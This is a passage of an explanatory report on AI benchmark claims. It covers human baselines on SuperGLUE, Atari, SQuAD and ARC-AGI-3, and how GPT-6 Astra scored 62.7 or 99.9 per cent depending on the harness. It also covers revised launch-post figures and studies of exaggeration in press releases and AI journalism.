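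Pay on SuperGLUE's tasks ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour. Some of the official answers were wrong. In one passage, shower gel is described as an acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the official answer is that washing your hair with it is bad. In another question, "Mass of the object" is marked correct and "The object's mass" is marked wrong. A careful reader loses points on such questions, while a system can learn accidental patterns in the training data that lead it to the official answer. Tedeschi and colleagues conclude that the evidence did not support claims of superhuman ability, but did not show that people were better either.

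Whether a program looks superhuman at video games depends on the skill of the human it is compared with. Researchers usually report Atari scores on a scale where random play is 0 per cent and a human games tester, who had about two hours' practice per game, is 100 per cent. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) put the human world records on the same scale, and the median record was 4,400 per cent. Rainbow, a leading program of the time, had a median of about 200 per cent. When the researchers retrained it under stricter rules and made the world record the new 100 per cent, its median was 2.83 per cent, and it beat the record in 3 of 58 games.

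A world record is a high standard because it is the best result from many devoted players, some of whom played for hours. Earlier tests had stopped the programs after 30 minutes, which would have put many records out of reach, so Toromanoff and colleagues removed the limit. Anyone who calls a program "superhuman" has chosen to compare it with the best humans. It would have been accurate to call the programs "better than a tester with two hours' practice", which is still impressive for a program that learned from the screen.

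The broadest review, *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025), examined 115 human baselines and provided a reporting checklist. Romero and colleagues, whose team includes Wei, summarise the recurring problems it found as small or convenient samples, different test questions for people and models, and missing margins of error.

### One line marked "human"

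Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, includes a chart of 11 benchmarks with a single horizontal line labelled "Human baseline". Each point on a curve is the best model's score that year divided by the human score on that benchmark, so 105 per cent means 5 per cent above the baseline. Several curves start far below the line and cross it within a few years.

The human score can come from very different kinds of people. On SQuAD 2.0 they are crowd workers whose answers were put to a vote. On GPQA Diamond, a set of advanced science questions, they are subject specialists, who average about 70 per cent. The best-known human score on ImageNet, a test of labelling photographs, is the 5.1 per cent error rate of one researcher who labelled 1,500 images. A second person, who labelled fewer, got 12 per cent wrong. In the paper that introduced the MATH benchmark, a computer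 science student who did not much like mathematics scored about 40 per cent, and a three-time Olympiad gold medallist scored 90 per cent. A model scoring 50 per cent would have 125 per cent of the student's score and 56 per cent of the medallist's.

Heights above the line are not comparable either, because one curve can rise much higher than another just because the human score was lower. A perfect model can reach only 105 per cent of the baseline if people score 95 per cent, but 143 per cent if specialists score 70 per cent.

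Mitchell's warning about benchmark names was a reply to the journal *Nature*, which had reported on the 2024 edition of the index under a headline about AI beating humans at basic tasks. She also pointed out that systems can use shortcuts. One appeared to recognise skin cancer in photographs but was using a ruler as a cue, because photographs of harmless growths were less likely to include one. Her objection would apply even if every baseline came from a large sample of skilled people, because it concerns the test rather than the people the machine was compared with.

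Stanford HAI cautions that its chart covers only tasks that suit structured testing and may miss abilities that matter in real use. The chart still shows how quickly models improve on a given test, because the human score stays fixed, but it cannot show when AI overtook humans in general.

### When a crude baseline is good enough

Crude human baselines are defensible because they take little work and often give the right answer. SQuAD needed several answers per question anyway to check its data, so producing a human score took almost no extra work. In 2016 SQuAD's own program had an F1 of 51.0, against 86.8 for people. Any human score in the table above would have shown that the program was far behind. The method of measuring the human score matters when programs and people score close together, as they did in January 2018.

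Better human baselines have also tended only to delay the machine's victory, by a year or two. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) acknowledged that the human score on the first SQuAD came from one person's performance and was probably too low. For SQuAD 2.0 they added more than 50,000 questions that the passage does not answer, allowed people a minute per question and took the majority vote of an average of nearly five answers to each. The best system they tested scored 66.3 against 89.5 for people, and a program that refused to answer anything would have scored 48.9. A system had matched the human score by March 2019, ten months later.

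More recent models have passed expert baselines too. Romero and colleagues give scores of 85 to 88 per cent for leading models on GPQA Diamond, well above the specialists' 70 per cent. A claim that relied on too low a human score was therefore premature or badly supported, but it may be true today. Some newer benchmarks, including ARC-AGI-3, base their scoring on results from human testers.

### The whole world as the norm group

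Romero and colleagues propose comparing machines with the world's population instead of choosing a new human group for each test. Their scale ranks a question by the share of that population that could answer it. They started with text-only questions that people had already answered in school surveys, reasoning tests and a large British health study. A language model rated how much each question requires each of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge, on levels from 0 to 5 or more. A language model then estimated the success rate for the whole world from the question, the success rate in the original sample and a description of the people in it. The estimate allowed for age, schooling, language and forgetting.

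Nobody can check the worldwide estimates directly, so the researchers tested the method by predicting a full sample's results from those of one subgroup, such as its younger members. On a set of reasoning tests, the best model's predictions were off by 3 percentage points on average, compared with about 7 for assuming that the full sample would do as well as the subgroup. On an international school survey of mathematics and science, the errors were 12 to 16 points, and the models' predictions correlated less closely with the true results (about 0.5 to 0.7) than the subgroups' unadjusted results did (about 0.83). The adjustment apparently made the estimates worse on the more culturally varied test, which is a serious problem for a method that has to extrapolate to the whole world.

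The work also found that the share of people who succeed at a given level differs between scales. The original scales assumed that this share falls by a factor of ten with each level, so that about one person in 1,000 succeeds at level 3. After calibration, the factor was about 5 for knowledge and 32 for tasks with a large volume of material. At those rates, about one person in 130 would succeed at level 3 for knowledge, and one in 33,000 for volume. For comprehension the factor was close to 1, so the levels hardly separated easy questions from hard ones.

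If the estimates improve, such a scale could replace the mixture of students, specialists and crowd workers used to set the "human" line. It would help least with professional work. Almost nobody in the world could solve the cases in Microsoft's study, so a system that solved a few would rank far above the typical person, but a patient wants to know whether the system is better than a doctor who can look things up.

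### Testing people together with AI

The doctors in Microsoft's study could not use AI, although doctors increasingly can at work. In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue that the field should shift its main effort from contests between people and machines to measuring how much better people do with a machine's help. They worry that contests steer developers towards replacing workers, and that benchmarks seldom reward a system for asking a good question, admitting uncertainty or helping its user learn. They cite research in which making an AI more accurate on its own made teams of people and AI perform worse, because people found it harder to predict when the AI would be wrong.

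A benchmark can test a new model in hours, while a study with people takes longer and costs more because it needs recruitment and ethical approval. To address this, Kulveit and colleagues propose three tiers: automatic tests for basic screening, simulated users for quick experiments, and real participants for systems close to release. They concede that simulated users tend to lack human biases, fatigue and variety, and so cannot replace real participants. They would still test a machine alone if it has to work alone, as a driverless car does.

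Humans working with AI can do worse than the AI alone. In Google's diagnosis study, clinicians who could consult the model listed the right diagnosis in 52 per cent of cases, compared with 44 per cent when they used search and 59 per cent for the model on its own. Either the clinicians dismissed some of the model's correct suggestions, or their questions did not elicit them.

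## How could one model score both 62.7 and 99.9 per cent?

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, got both scores on the same set of puzzle games because the testers ran it with two harnesses. It scored 62.7 per cent with the harness that discarded its private reasoning after every move, and 99.9 per cent with the one that kept it. OpenAI published the 99.9 beside a score of 7.8 for its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played under the same conditions as Astra did when it scored 62.7.

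The machine's test conditions can affect a comparison with people as much as the choice of human testers does. Astra's case is unusually easy to study because the makers of the test published the results from both harnesses.

### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit co-founded by the researcher François Chollet, released the games in March 2026 as a benchmark called ARC-AGI-3. Each game appears on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. Players can press a few keys or click on a square, depending on the game. Nobody tells them the rules or the aim, so they have to work these out by experiment and then apply what they have learned across at least six levels.

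*Schema: Discovering Unknown Environments* (*Schema*, 2026) reports 25 public, 55 "semi-private" and 55 private games. Astra's two scores come from the semi-private games. ARC Prize keeps these secret but has to send them to a company's servers to test that company's models. It requires the company not to retain them, though it acknowledges that some could still leak over time.

A system has to finish a level efficiently to score well. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the system takes *a* actions, its score for that level is (*h*/*a*)², up to a cap. With a baseline of 30 actions, a system that takes 60 gets 25 per cent. Later levels count for more than early ones.

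To set the baseline, ARC Prize paid about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, to play its games. According to *VISTA* (2026), ten first-time players tried each game, with a limit of 30 minutes, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. ARC Prize revised or dropped games that were too hard, according to its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed that level.

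People who got stuck on a level therefore have no effect on its baseline, which reflects the more successful players. OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester would score 48 per cent. The company benefits from a low human figure, but anyone can check the records for the public games.

This makes ARC Prize's own first comparison misleading. Its paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), contrasts humans, who "can solve 100% of the environments", with leading AI systems, which scored below 1 per cent in March. The human figure means that at least two people finished each game, while the AI figure measures efficiency. On the efficiency scale, the average person would have scored less than 50 per cent, still far above the AI systems.

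Scores from March also need care because ARC Prize changed the scoring on 14 April. Until then, according to *Workspace Optimization* (2026), the baseline was the second-best human on each level, which is harder to match than the median. ARC Prize also changed 15 games that day and raised the maximum score for a level from 100 to 115 per cent.

### What each harness kept

ARC Prize's standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal software. The model can keep notes it chooses to write, but it loses the private reasoning behind each move. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published five weeks before Astra's launch, described a second problem. Once the record of a game passed 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest part. A grid has 4,096 squares, so at one character per square the record would hold only about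 42 grids, and some games last for hundreds of moves. A person in the same position would have to play from brief notes, with no memory of why they made their earlier moves.

The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, uses two features OpenAI offers to developers. "Retained reasoning" keeps the model's thinking from one move to the next, and "compaction" replaces older parts of a long record with a summary instead of deleting them.

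ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and cost at each of six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
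| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7 per cent even when ARC Prize set its reasoning effort to "none", 34 percentage points more than its best result with the standard harness. This is probably because Astra could work out the games with either harness but, with the standard one, kept losing what it had worked out. Having to start again also costs money and time. When Astra solved a game with both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49 per cent fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast.

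The usual comparison of 62.7 with 99.9 per cent mixes two effort levels, because Astra scored highest at "max" with one harness and at "high" with the other. The adapter added 36 points at max effort and 45 at high effort.

Small differences in the table may be due to luck. ARC Prize's policy is to run each test once, so nobody can tell whether Astra plays better at high effort (99.9) than at max (98.6). In the standard harness, Astra oddly did worse with low effort than with none, and a second run might have shown whether that was chance. Repeating the tests would have been expensive, since all 12 had already cost more than ARC Prize's own limit of $10,000 per run.

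### Comparing Astra with Sol

In its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI listed Astra at 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 30.2. In a footnote attached only to Astra's score, OpenAI said it had used its own harness, "which changes two settings to better match real-world performance". The company did not name the settings, give the score of 62.7 or mention that the other two models had been tested under different conditions.

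OpenAI knew how much those settings mattered. In July it had tested Sol on the 25 public games and found that the same two features raised its score from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. The available results for the two models are:

| Model | Standard harness | With both features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, semi-private games | 7.8% | No published score found |
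| GPT-6 Astra, semi-private games | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The like-for-like comparison is 62.7 against 7.8, an eightfold improvement. Comparing 99.9 with 7.8 makes the improvement look nearly thirteenfold. Comparing 99.9 with 38.3 treats the harnesses equally but mixes two sets of games, so it is only a rough guide. It suggests that Astra would still lead by about 60 points if both models kept their reasoning.

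The 99.9 is a genuine score. The fault is in the inference, because the two published numbers do not show how much better Astra is than Sol. News coverage then dropped the footnote. On launch day, Fortune (2026) gave scores of 7.8 per cent for Sol and 30 per cent for Opus 5. The technology site The Next Web (TNW) later admitted that its launch story had compared 99.9 with 7.8 without mentioning the harness, and that a follow-up had reported human parity on the same basis.

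TNW's correction was careful, but its headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, overcorrected. The two features had raised Sol's score only to 38.3 per cent, so they cannot account for 99.9 per cent on their own. Astra needed both its own ability and a harness that let it keep its reasoning.

### "Welcome to the AGI era"

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended a launch-day briefing for reporters by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." He had told them he personally believed OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). That headline attributes Brockman's remark to the company. Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) was more exact, reporting that OpenAI was not officially calling the model AGI but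 that its president thought "we're there".

TNW wrote that OpenAI had declared the AGI era "on the strength of a 99.9% score". But Brockman seems to have had a different reason, because Fortune reported that he linked the start of the era to AI that can use a computer as a person does. And no score on puzzle games could show that a system meets the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, which concerns economically valuable work.

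ARC Prize, which made the test, called the result a major milestone but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Knoop, its other co-founder, said the evidence was lacking. When ARC Prize launched the benchmark, it warned that a perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most problems people face. ARC Prize also expects a future AGI to solve the games with the standard harness, which Astra did not do.

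ARC Prize did find that Astra had reached human parity in a narrower sense. At max effort with the adapter, it took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay more efficient even after machines learned to finish the games. In OpenAI's launch post, ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, described the result as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". His quotation did not mention the harness.

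The adapter is arguably the better choice for this comparison. Human players remembered their thinking from one move to the next, so a harness that discards a model's reasoning between moves puts it at a disadvantage they didn't have. The standard harness is more useful for comparing models from different companies. Neither makes the conditions identical, because the players had a time limit and the model could store far more detail.

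A model that matches humans in actions can still cost much more per game. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

Astra could have practised on similar games. ARC Prize believes that models had practised on tasks like those in its two earlier benchmarks, by accident or design. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, the model used the benchmark's colour numbering in its reasoning, although the prompt had not mentioned it. The designers of ARC-AGI-3 tried to make practice less useful by making each game different from existing video games and from the others in the set. ARC Prize has not reported a similar clue for Astra, but OpenAI could have trained it on invented games without leaving one.

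Astra's lead over Sol, another OpenAI model, was much smaller on an index of many benchmarks compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis than on ARC-AGI-3. Astra scored 61.2 on the index and Sol 60.9, according to OpenAI's own table. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.7. An average can hide large gains in particular skills, and Astra did improve greatly on several science and security tests.

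### Scores that changed after publication

OpenAI published its launch post shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time on 3 September, withdrew it, and republished it later that afternoon with several numbers changed. Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the page in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, a report for Fortune.

| Figure in the post | First copy, 2:23 p.m. | Later that afternoon | Evening of 4 September |
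|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Sol, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| Sol, recent version of ExploitBench | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% |

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra's FrontierMath score stayed at 97.6 per cent, so the drop in Fable 5.1's score briefly widened Astra's lead from about 10 points to about 20. But the change to ExploitBench helped Sol and made Astra's improvement look smaller, and TNW noted that two of Anthropic's scores on a health benchmark went up.

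OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluation results vary by a few percentage points, depending on the version of the model, the software around it and the run. It said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its "best estimate of available model performance". It would not say why it had withdrawn the post, only that the reason had nothing to do with the scores. It had earlier blamed a fault in its publishing system and then an internet outage.

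Variation between runs could explain more than it first appears to. Most of the FrontierMath figures match scores on a 41-question test, where 36 correct answers give 87.8 per cent and 32 give 78.0. If the test is that short, Fable 5.1's drop of almost 10 points is a difference of four questions. The test's length is inferred from the percentages, and variation between runs would not explain why OpenAI replaced one run's result with another's on the afternoon of a launch.

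By 5 September OpenAI had restored two of the original figures, 87.8 for Fable 5.1 and 5.5 for Sol on ExploitBench. It added a footnote explaining that a 300-turn limit had lowered Sol's score, and that Sol had scored 11.5 per cent when it ran into fewer limits. Sol's 7.8 on ARC-AGI-3 had no similar note, although its harness had lowered that score too.

Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score had also changed before publication. The draft that OpenAI sent to journalists under embargo gave it as 98.6 per cent, which matches ARC Prize's adapter result at max effort. The published 99.9 matches the result at high effort. Elsewhere in the post, OpenAI stated that its scores were "the maximum at any effort", so it probably replaced the max-effort result with the best of the six results, though this is an inference. OpenAI said that adjusting a draft before publication was normal, and also pointed to a finding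 by ARC Prize. Fortune reported the published score as 99.99, and Chollet gave the standard-harness score as 66 in a social media post.

Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, called the practice "benchmaxxing", meaning that a company repeats a test under different conditions until the score improves. They also found that OpenAI's system card did not give the number of questions in its hallucination test, so readers cannot calculate a margin of error. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI was less worried. He said scores often change in the last hours before a launch, but he wanted companies to state what they had revised. Anyone who copied the table that afternoon got numbers that OpenAI soon abandoned. The archived copies cannot show anyone's motives, but OpenAI's return to some of its first figures suggests confusion at least as much as a plan.

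### What customers get

The best argument for the 99.9 per cent score is that it reflects the product people use. ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's tool for programmers, keep the model's reasoning and summarise long conversations. Both features are documented, and any developer can turn them on. In July OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures a model together with its settings, and that a test should use the settings customers have.

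Chollet largely agreed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses that developers build for the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format, but considered general settings "fair game" if they are available to all users. He acknowledged that allowing such settings could make companies' results harder to compare, but found this acceptable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

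That condition is the weak point in OpenAI's defence, because OpenAI did not report Astra's settings clearly. The Decoder's headline has a similar problem, since Sol's 38.3 per cent beat Opus 5's 30.2 only if one ignores that Opus 5 used the official harness. The official test was also arguably unfair to OpenAI, because ARC Prize may have used an older interface that lacked features already available for Claude.

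OpenAI sells both a model and an assembled system, although TNW objected that an assembled system had scored 99.9 per cent while OpenAI was selling a model. ChatGPT subscribers get the assembled system, so the higher score is more relevant to them. A company that connects Astra to its own software may not keep the model's reasoning, in which case the lower score is a useful warning. ARC Prize now publishes both results with labels, so readers can choose between them, and a safety assessor may choose differently from a buyer.

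A harness can also do much more than preserve a model's memory. With one built by Nvidia, Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2 per cent to clearing every level, according to TNW. ARC Prize ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run its own programs. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find a route, another to handle combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats the result as the combined performance of the model and its software.

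### One success in eight, or eight out of eight

A model can also get two very different scores with the same harness, depending on how testers count repeated attempts, and the gap widens as the number of attempts grows. If a model has a 40 per cent chance of answering a question correctly, it has a 98.3 per cent chance of being right at least once in eight independent attempts (1 − 0.6⁸), but less than a 0.1 per cent chance of being right all eight times (0.4⁸). To get all eight right 92 per cent of the time, it would need a 99 per cent chance of being right on each attempt.

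The "at least once" score is useful if something can pick out the correct answer, such as an automatic test of whether code works. Without such a check, the user can't tell which of the eight answers to trust.

Real attempts are rarely independent, because a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same tasks. OpenAI's launch post reports results on SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out how a program operates without seeing its source code. Sol solved 55.9 per cent of the tasks on a single attempt. If its chances had been the same on every task and every attempt, it would have solved about 96 per cent within four attempts, but it solved only 68.7 per cent. Astra went from 88.0 to 99.2 per cent, so most of its failures on a single attempt were on tasks it could solve within four.

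*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is Google DeepMind's test of consistency on easy questions. It has 544 questions, some with pictures, such as how many coffee mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, and the test scores models by two rules. A family counts under the lenient rule if at least one of four attempts is correct, and under the strict rule only if all four are.

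The top five models got 96 to 98 per cent of single answers right and scored 100 per cent under the lenient rule. Under the strict rule they scored between 80.5 and 92.4 per cent, averaging 85.8. If a model is right 97 per cent of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will get four answers in a row right about 89 per cent of the time, so requiring four correct answers accounts for much of the drop. Across all 18 models tested, scores under the two rules differed by 7.6 to 80.1 points. Rojas names GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to the September model, as the leader, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

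These scores do not measure how often models fail at easy questions in general, because the researchers were looking for weak spots. They kept a starting question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong in four attempts, and if a failure would look absurd to a person. Of the wrong answers, 73 per cent involved visual perception. The exam is more useful for comparing how consistent models are. Google's own model came third, which weakens any suspicion that the company designed the test to favour it.

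### Gemini Ultra, o3 and Llama 4

Companies had published uneven comparisons before Astra. In December 2023 Google announced that Gemini Ultra was the first model to outperform human experts on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Its score of 90.0 per cent came from a method that sampled 32 answers with written reasoning and took the majority answer when enough of them agreed. Google compared this with 86.4 per cent for GPT-4, which had answered once after seeing five examples. Google's technical report also gave like-for-like results, in which Gemini led by 90.0 to 87.3 with the 32-sample method and GPT-4 led by 86.4 to 83.7 with five examples and one answer. Gemini beat the human experts' estimated score of 89.8 per cent only with the 32-sample method.

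A year later OpenAI previewed o3, the first model to do well on ARC-AGI-1, the original version of Chollet's puzzles. ARC Prize published scores of 75.7 per cent with a limited computing budget and 87.5 per cent with about 172 times as much. The model OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different version, which scored 53 per cent at medium effort. On FrontierMath, OpenAI had reported more than 25 per cent for o3 in December 2024, but Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, got about 10 per cent from the released model. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power, a better harness or a different selection of problems. The earlier scores may therefore have been accurate for the preview, but customers could not get the same results from the released model.

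Meta's launch of Llama 4 in April 2025 had a more serious fault. The company advertised second place on LMArena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the one they prefer. It had entered an "experimental" version tuned for conversation, which it disclosed in small print, and released a different one for people to download. The downloadable version came 32nd when LMArena tested it. Astra's users could turn on the two features that produced its score of 99.9 per cent, but people who downloaded Llama 4 could not get the second-place version by changing a setting. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later said that the company had fudged the results, according to TNW.

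## Who adds the exaggeration, press offices or journalists?

In health research, most of the exaggeration in news stories is already in the press release, though journalists add some. The best evidence comes from Cardiff University, where researchers compared hundreds of scientific papers with the press releases and news stories about them. The same pattern may not hold for AI, because companies often announce results without a separate scientific paper.

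### What happened to 462 health studies

For *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (2014), Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues collected 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, along with the papers behind them and 668 news stories. They checked the releases and stories against the peer-reviewed papers for three kinds of exaggeration: stronger advice to readers, stronger claims about causes, and results from animals or cells applied to people.

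The study rated the strength of causal claims on a seven-point scale. For example, the claim that wine "might increase" cancer risk is stronger than the claim that it "is associated with" cancer, "can increase" is stronger still, and "increases" is the strongest. A press release or news story counted as exaggerated if its main claim was higher on the scale than the paper's. Two people independently coded about a quarter of the material and agreed 91 per cent of the time.

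| Kind of exaggeration | Releases that exaggerated | News that exaggerated when the release did | News that exaggerated when the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Claims about causes | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Animal or cell results applied to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

These rates imply that about 71 to 86 per cent of the exaggerated stories followed an exaggerated release, depending on the kind of exaggeration. In the rest, the journalist or editor added the exaggeration.

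For claims about causes, 81 per cent of news stories were exaggerated after an exaggerated press release, against 18 per cent after a restrained one, which makes exaggeration four and a half times as common. The study's summary reports this difference as an odds ratio of 20, which is easy to misread as "20 times as common". The odds are the share of stories that were exaggerated divided by the share that were not, so they were 81/19, or about 4.3, after an exaggerated release and 18/82, or about 0.2, after a restrained one.

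Exaggerated releases did not get significantly more coverage. Newspapers, broadcasters' websites or news agencies picked up 57 per cent of the releases that exaggerated a causal claim and 50 per cent of those that did not. The gap was also about seven points for the other two kinds of exaggeration. Chance could explain each gap, but the margins of error also include gains of 20 points or more.

The link between releases and news does not prove that one caused the other. Some papers may lead press officers and journalists to make the same mistake independently. Sumner and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the main explanation, because other research shows that journalists take much of their material from releases. They also warn against simply moving the blame from journalists to press officers. They assign most of the responsibility to scientists, who usually help to draft releases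 and approve them before they go out.

### A trial with altered press releases

The same researchers then tried changing the releases. For *Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019), nine British press offices sent them 312 releases shortly before publication, and they randomly assigned each release to one of four groups. For one group, they suggested wording for the headline and main claims that matched the evidence, such as "may" for a study that had found only a correlation. For another, they suggested a sentence explaining whether the study could show a cause. A third group got both suggestions, and a control group got a trivial one, such as "drink" for "beverage". The press offices could reject any suggestion.

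The researchers then examined 2,257 news items. They compared the releases by randomly assigned group, and also by final wording regardless of group.

| News outcome | With and without the suggestion (randomised) | With and without the wording in the final release |
|---|---|---|
| Headlines that suited the evidence | 56% and 52% | 60% and 32% |
| Main claims that suited the evidence | 62% and 60% | 67% and 39% |
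| Items that explained whether the study could show a cause | 15% and 10% | 20% and under 1% |

The randomised comparison is the better test of cause and effect, but the only statistically significant difference it found was in headlines. That difference came from the group that got both suggestions, where 62 per cent of headlines suited the evidence. In the group that got better claims without the explanatory sentence, 49 per cent did, slightly below the control group's 52 per cent.

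Wording may still matter, because the randomised groups ended up with similar releases. Press offices had become more cautious than they were before the trial, and they rejected about 40 per cent of the changes suggested for main claims. Among final releases about studies that had found only correlations, 91 per cent had a suitable main claim in the groups with suggested claims, compared with 82 per cent in the other groups. The much larger differences in the last column fit the 2014 findings, but a press office that writes carefully may also attract careful reporters.

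Cautious claims did not appear to reduce coverage. Journalists covered 55 per cent of releases whether or not the researchers had suggested better claims, though this is weak evidence because the two groups of releases differed so little. But journalists covered 66 per cent of releases that ended up with an explanatory sentence and 52 per cent of those without one, which is at least hard to reconcile with the common fear that caveats put journalists off.

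Press offices can evidently learn to exaggerate less. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, found that releases overstated causal claims less often after the 2014 study appeared, though they acknowledge that something else may have caused the improvement.

### How AI announcements differ

The Cardiff method depends on a peer-reviewed paper. An AI company usually launches a model with a blog post and a system card, both written by its own staff. The method would miss any exaggeration already in those documents. For example, OpenAI's technical report put GPT-4 in the top 10 per cent of bar exam candidates, so a newspaper that repeated the figure would have counted as accurate.

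Exaggerations about health and AI research also differ in kind. Health researchers mostly worry about correlation being reported as causation, or results in mice being applied to people. With AI, the usual problems are an unsuitable human comparison, an omitted test condition or a benchmark name that overstates what the test measures. Adams and colleagues expect their conclusions to apply to cautious wording in general, because journalists seemed to respond to how confident a claim sounded rather than to the study's design, but they say this still needs confirmation.

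The finding about coverage may also hold for AI companies, but it would mean less. A university's health study competes for attention with hundreds of others, whereas OpenAI can count on coverage of a new flagship model however modestly it describes the results. A bold claim can still change what the stories contain and who acts on them. As Forlini notes, high benchmark scores help companies win customers and hire engineers, and OpenAI was considering a stock market listing in 2027. A company could therefore gain from exaggeration even if it got no extra coverage.

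Unlike health reporters, who cannot repeat a study on mice, journalists covering AI can often try a new model on the day it comes out and look up independent test results soon afterwards.

Both press offices and journalists made errors in well-known AI cases. The University of Reading called the chatbot Eugene Goostman a "supercomputer" before correcting its release, and the university in Chicago put opposite headlines on two nearly identical accounts of ConceptNet. Among news outlets, the technology site Techstrong.ai called the 2026 Turing test result "official", and Live Science misreported one of GPT-4's bar exam percentiles. These cases cannot show which side is more often at fault, because critics and fact-checkers picked out many of them for their errors.

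### Eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism

*A checklist of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism*, by the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), lists mistakes they found repeatedly in AI news. They read more than 50 stories from *The New York Times*, CNN, the *Financial Times*, TechCrunch and VentureBeat, as they explain in the accompanying article, *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*. The pitfalls include exaggerated language, pictures of humanoid robots in stories about software, reliance on company sources and neglect of a system's limitations.

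Their most detailed example is a 2019 feature in *The New York Times* about Bakpax, a product for marking school work, in which they identified 19 problems. Nearly all the article's sources were company spokespeople. The reporter wrote that the system "teaches itself how to score", but it compared pupils' answers with correct answers that people had supplied. The article also repeated phrases from Bakpax's marketing, such as "auto-grade". In this case the exaggeration probably began with the company, but the newspaper published it as its own description.

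A qualification can appear in a news story and still have little effect. A CNN headline from the same year suggested that AI might diagnose disease as well as specialists. The research behind the story had also found that fewer than 1 per cent of the papers on such tools followed robust reporting practices. An outside expert told CNN that the real story was the "shoddy" standard of evaluation, but CNN put the quotation near the end, where fewer readers would see it.

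One pitfall is printing a performance figure without explaining it. Bloomberg reported that an algorithm for predicting crime "touts 90% accuracy", but did not explain what the 90 per cent referred to. A system that predicted "no burglary here tonight" for every street could be right far more than 90 per cent of the time, because most streets have no burglary on most nights.

The checklist is useful for spotting problems but does not show how common they are. Kapoor and Narayanan do not present their 50 stories as a random sample or report how many contained each pitfall. Unlike the Cardiff researchers, they did not compare every story with a press release. The list is too strict in counting any comparison of AI with human skills as a pitfall, since such a comparison can be fair if the reporter states the task and conditions. Its warning against describing AI systems as acting without human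 supervision is out of date, because some now do.

Other researchers also worry about reporters' dependence on developers. The AI researcher Abeba Birhane said that reporters "tend to just pick whatever the author or the model producer has said", according to Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy. She made the comment for a guide to reporting on AI that Kapoor wrote with two journalists, Hilke Schellmann and Ari Sen. This is her impression as an expert, and she gives no count of reporters' sources.

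### Embargoes, early access and headlines

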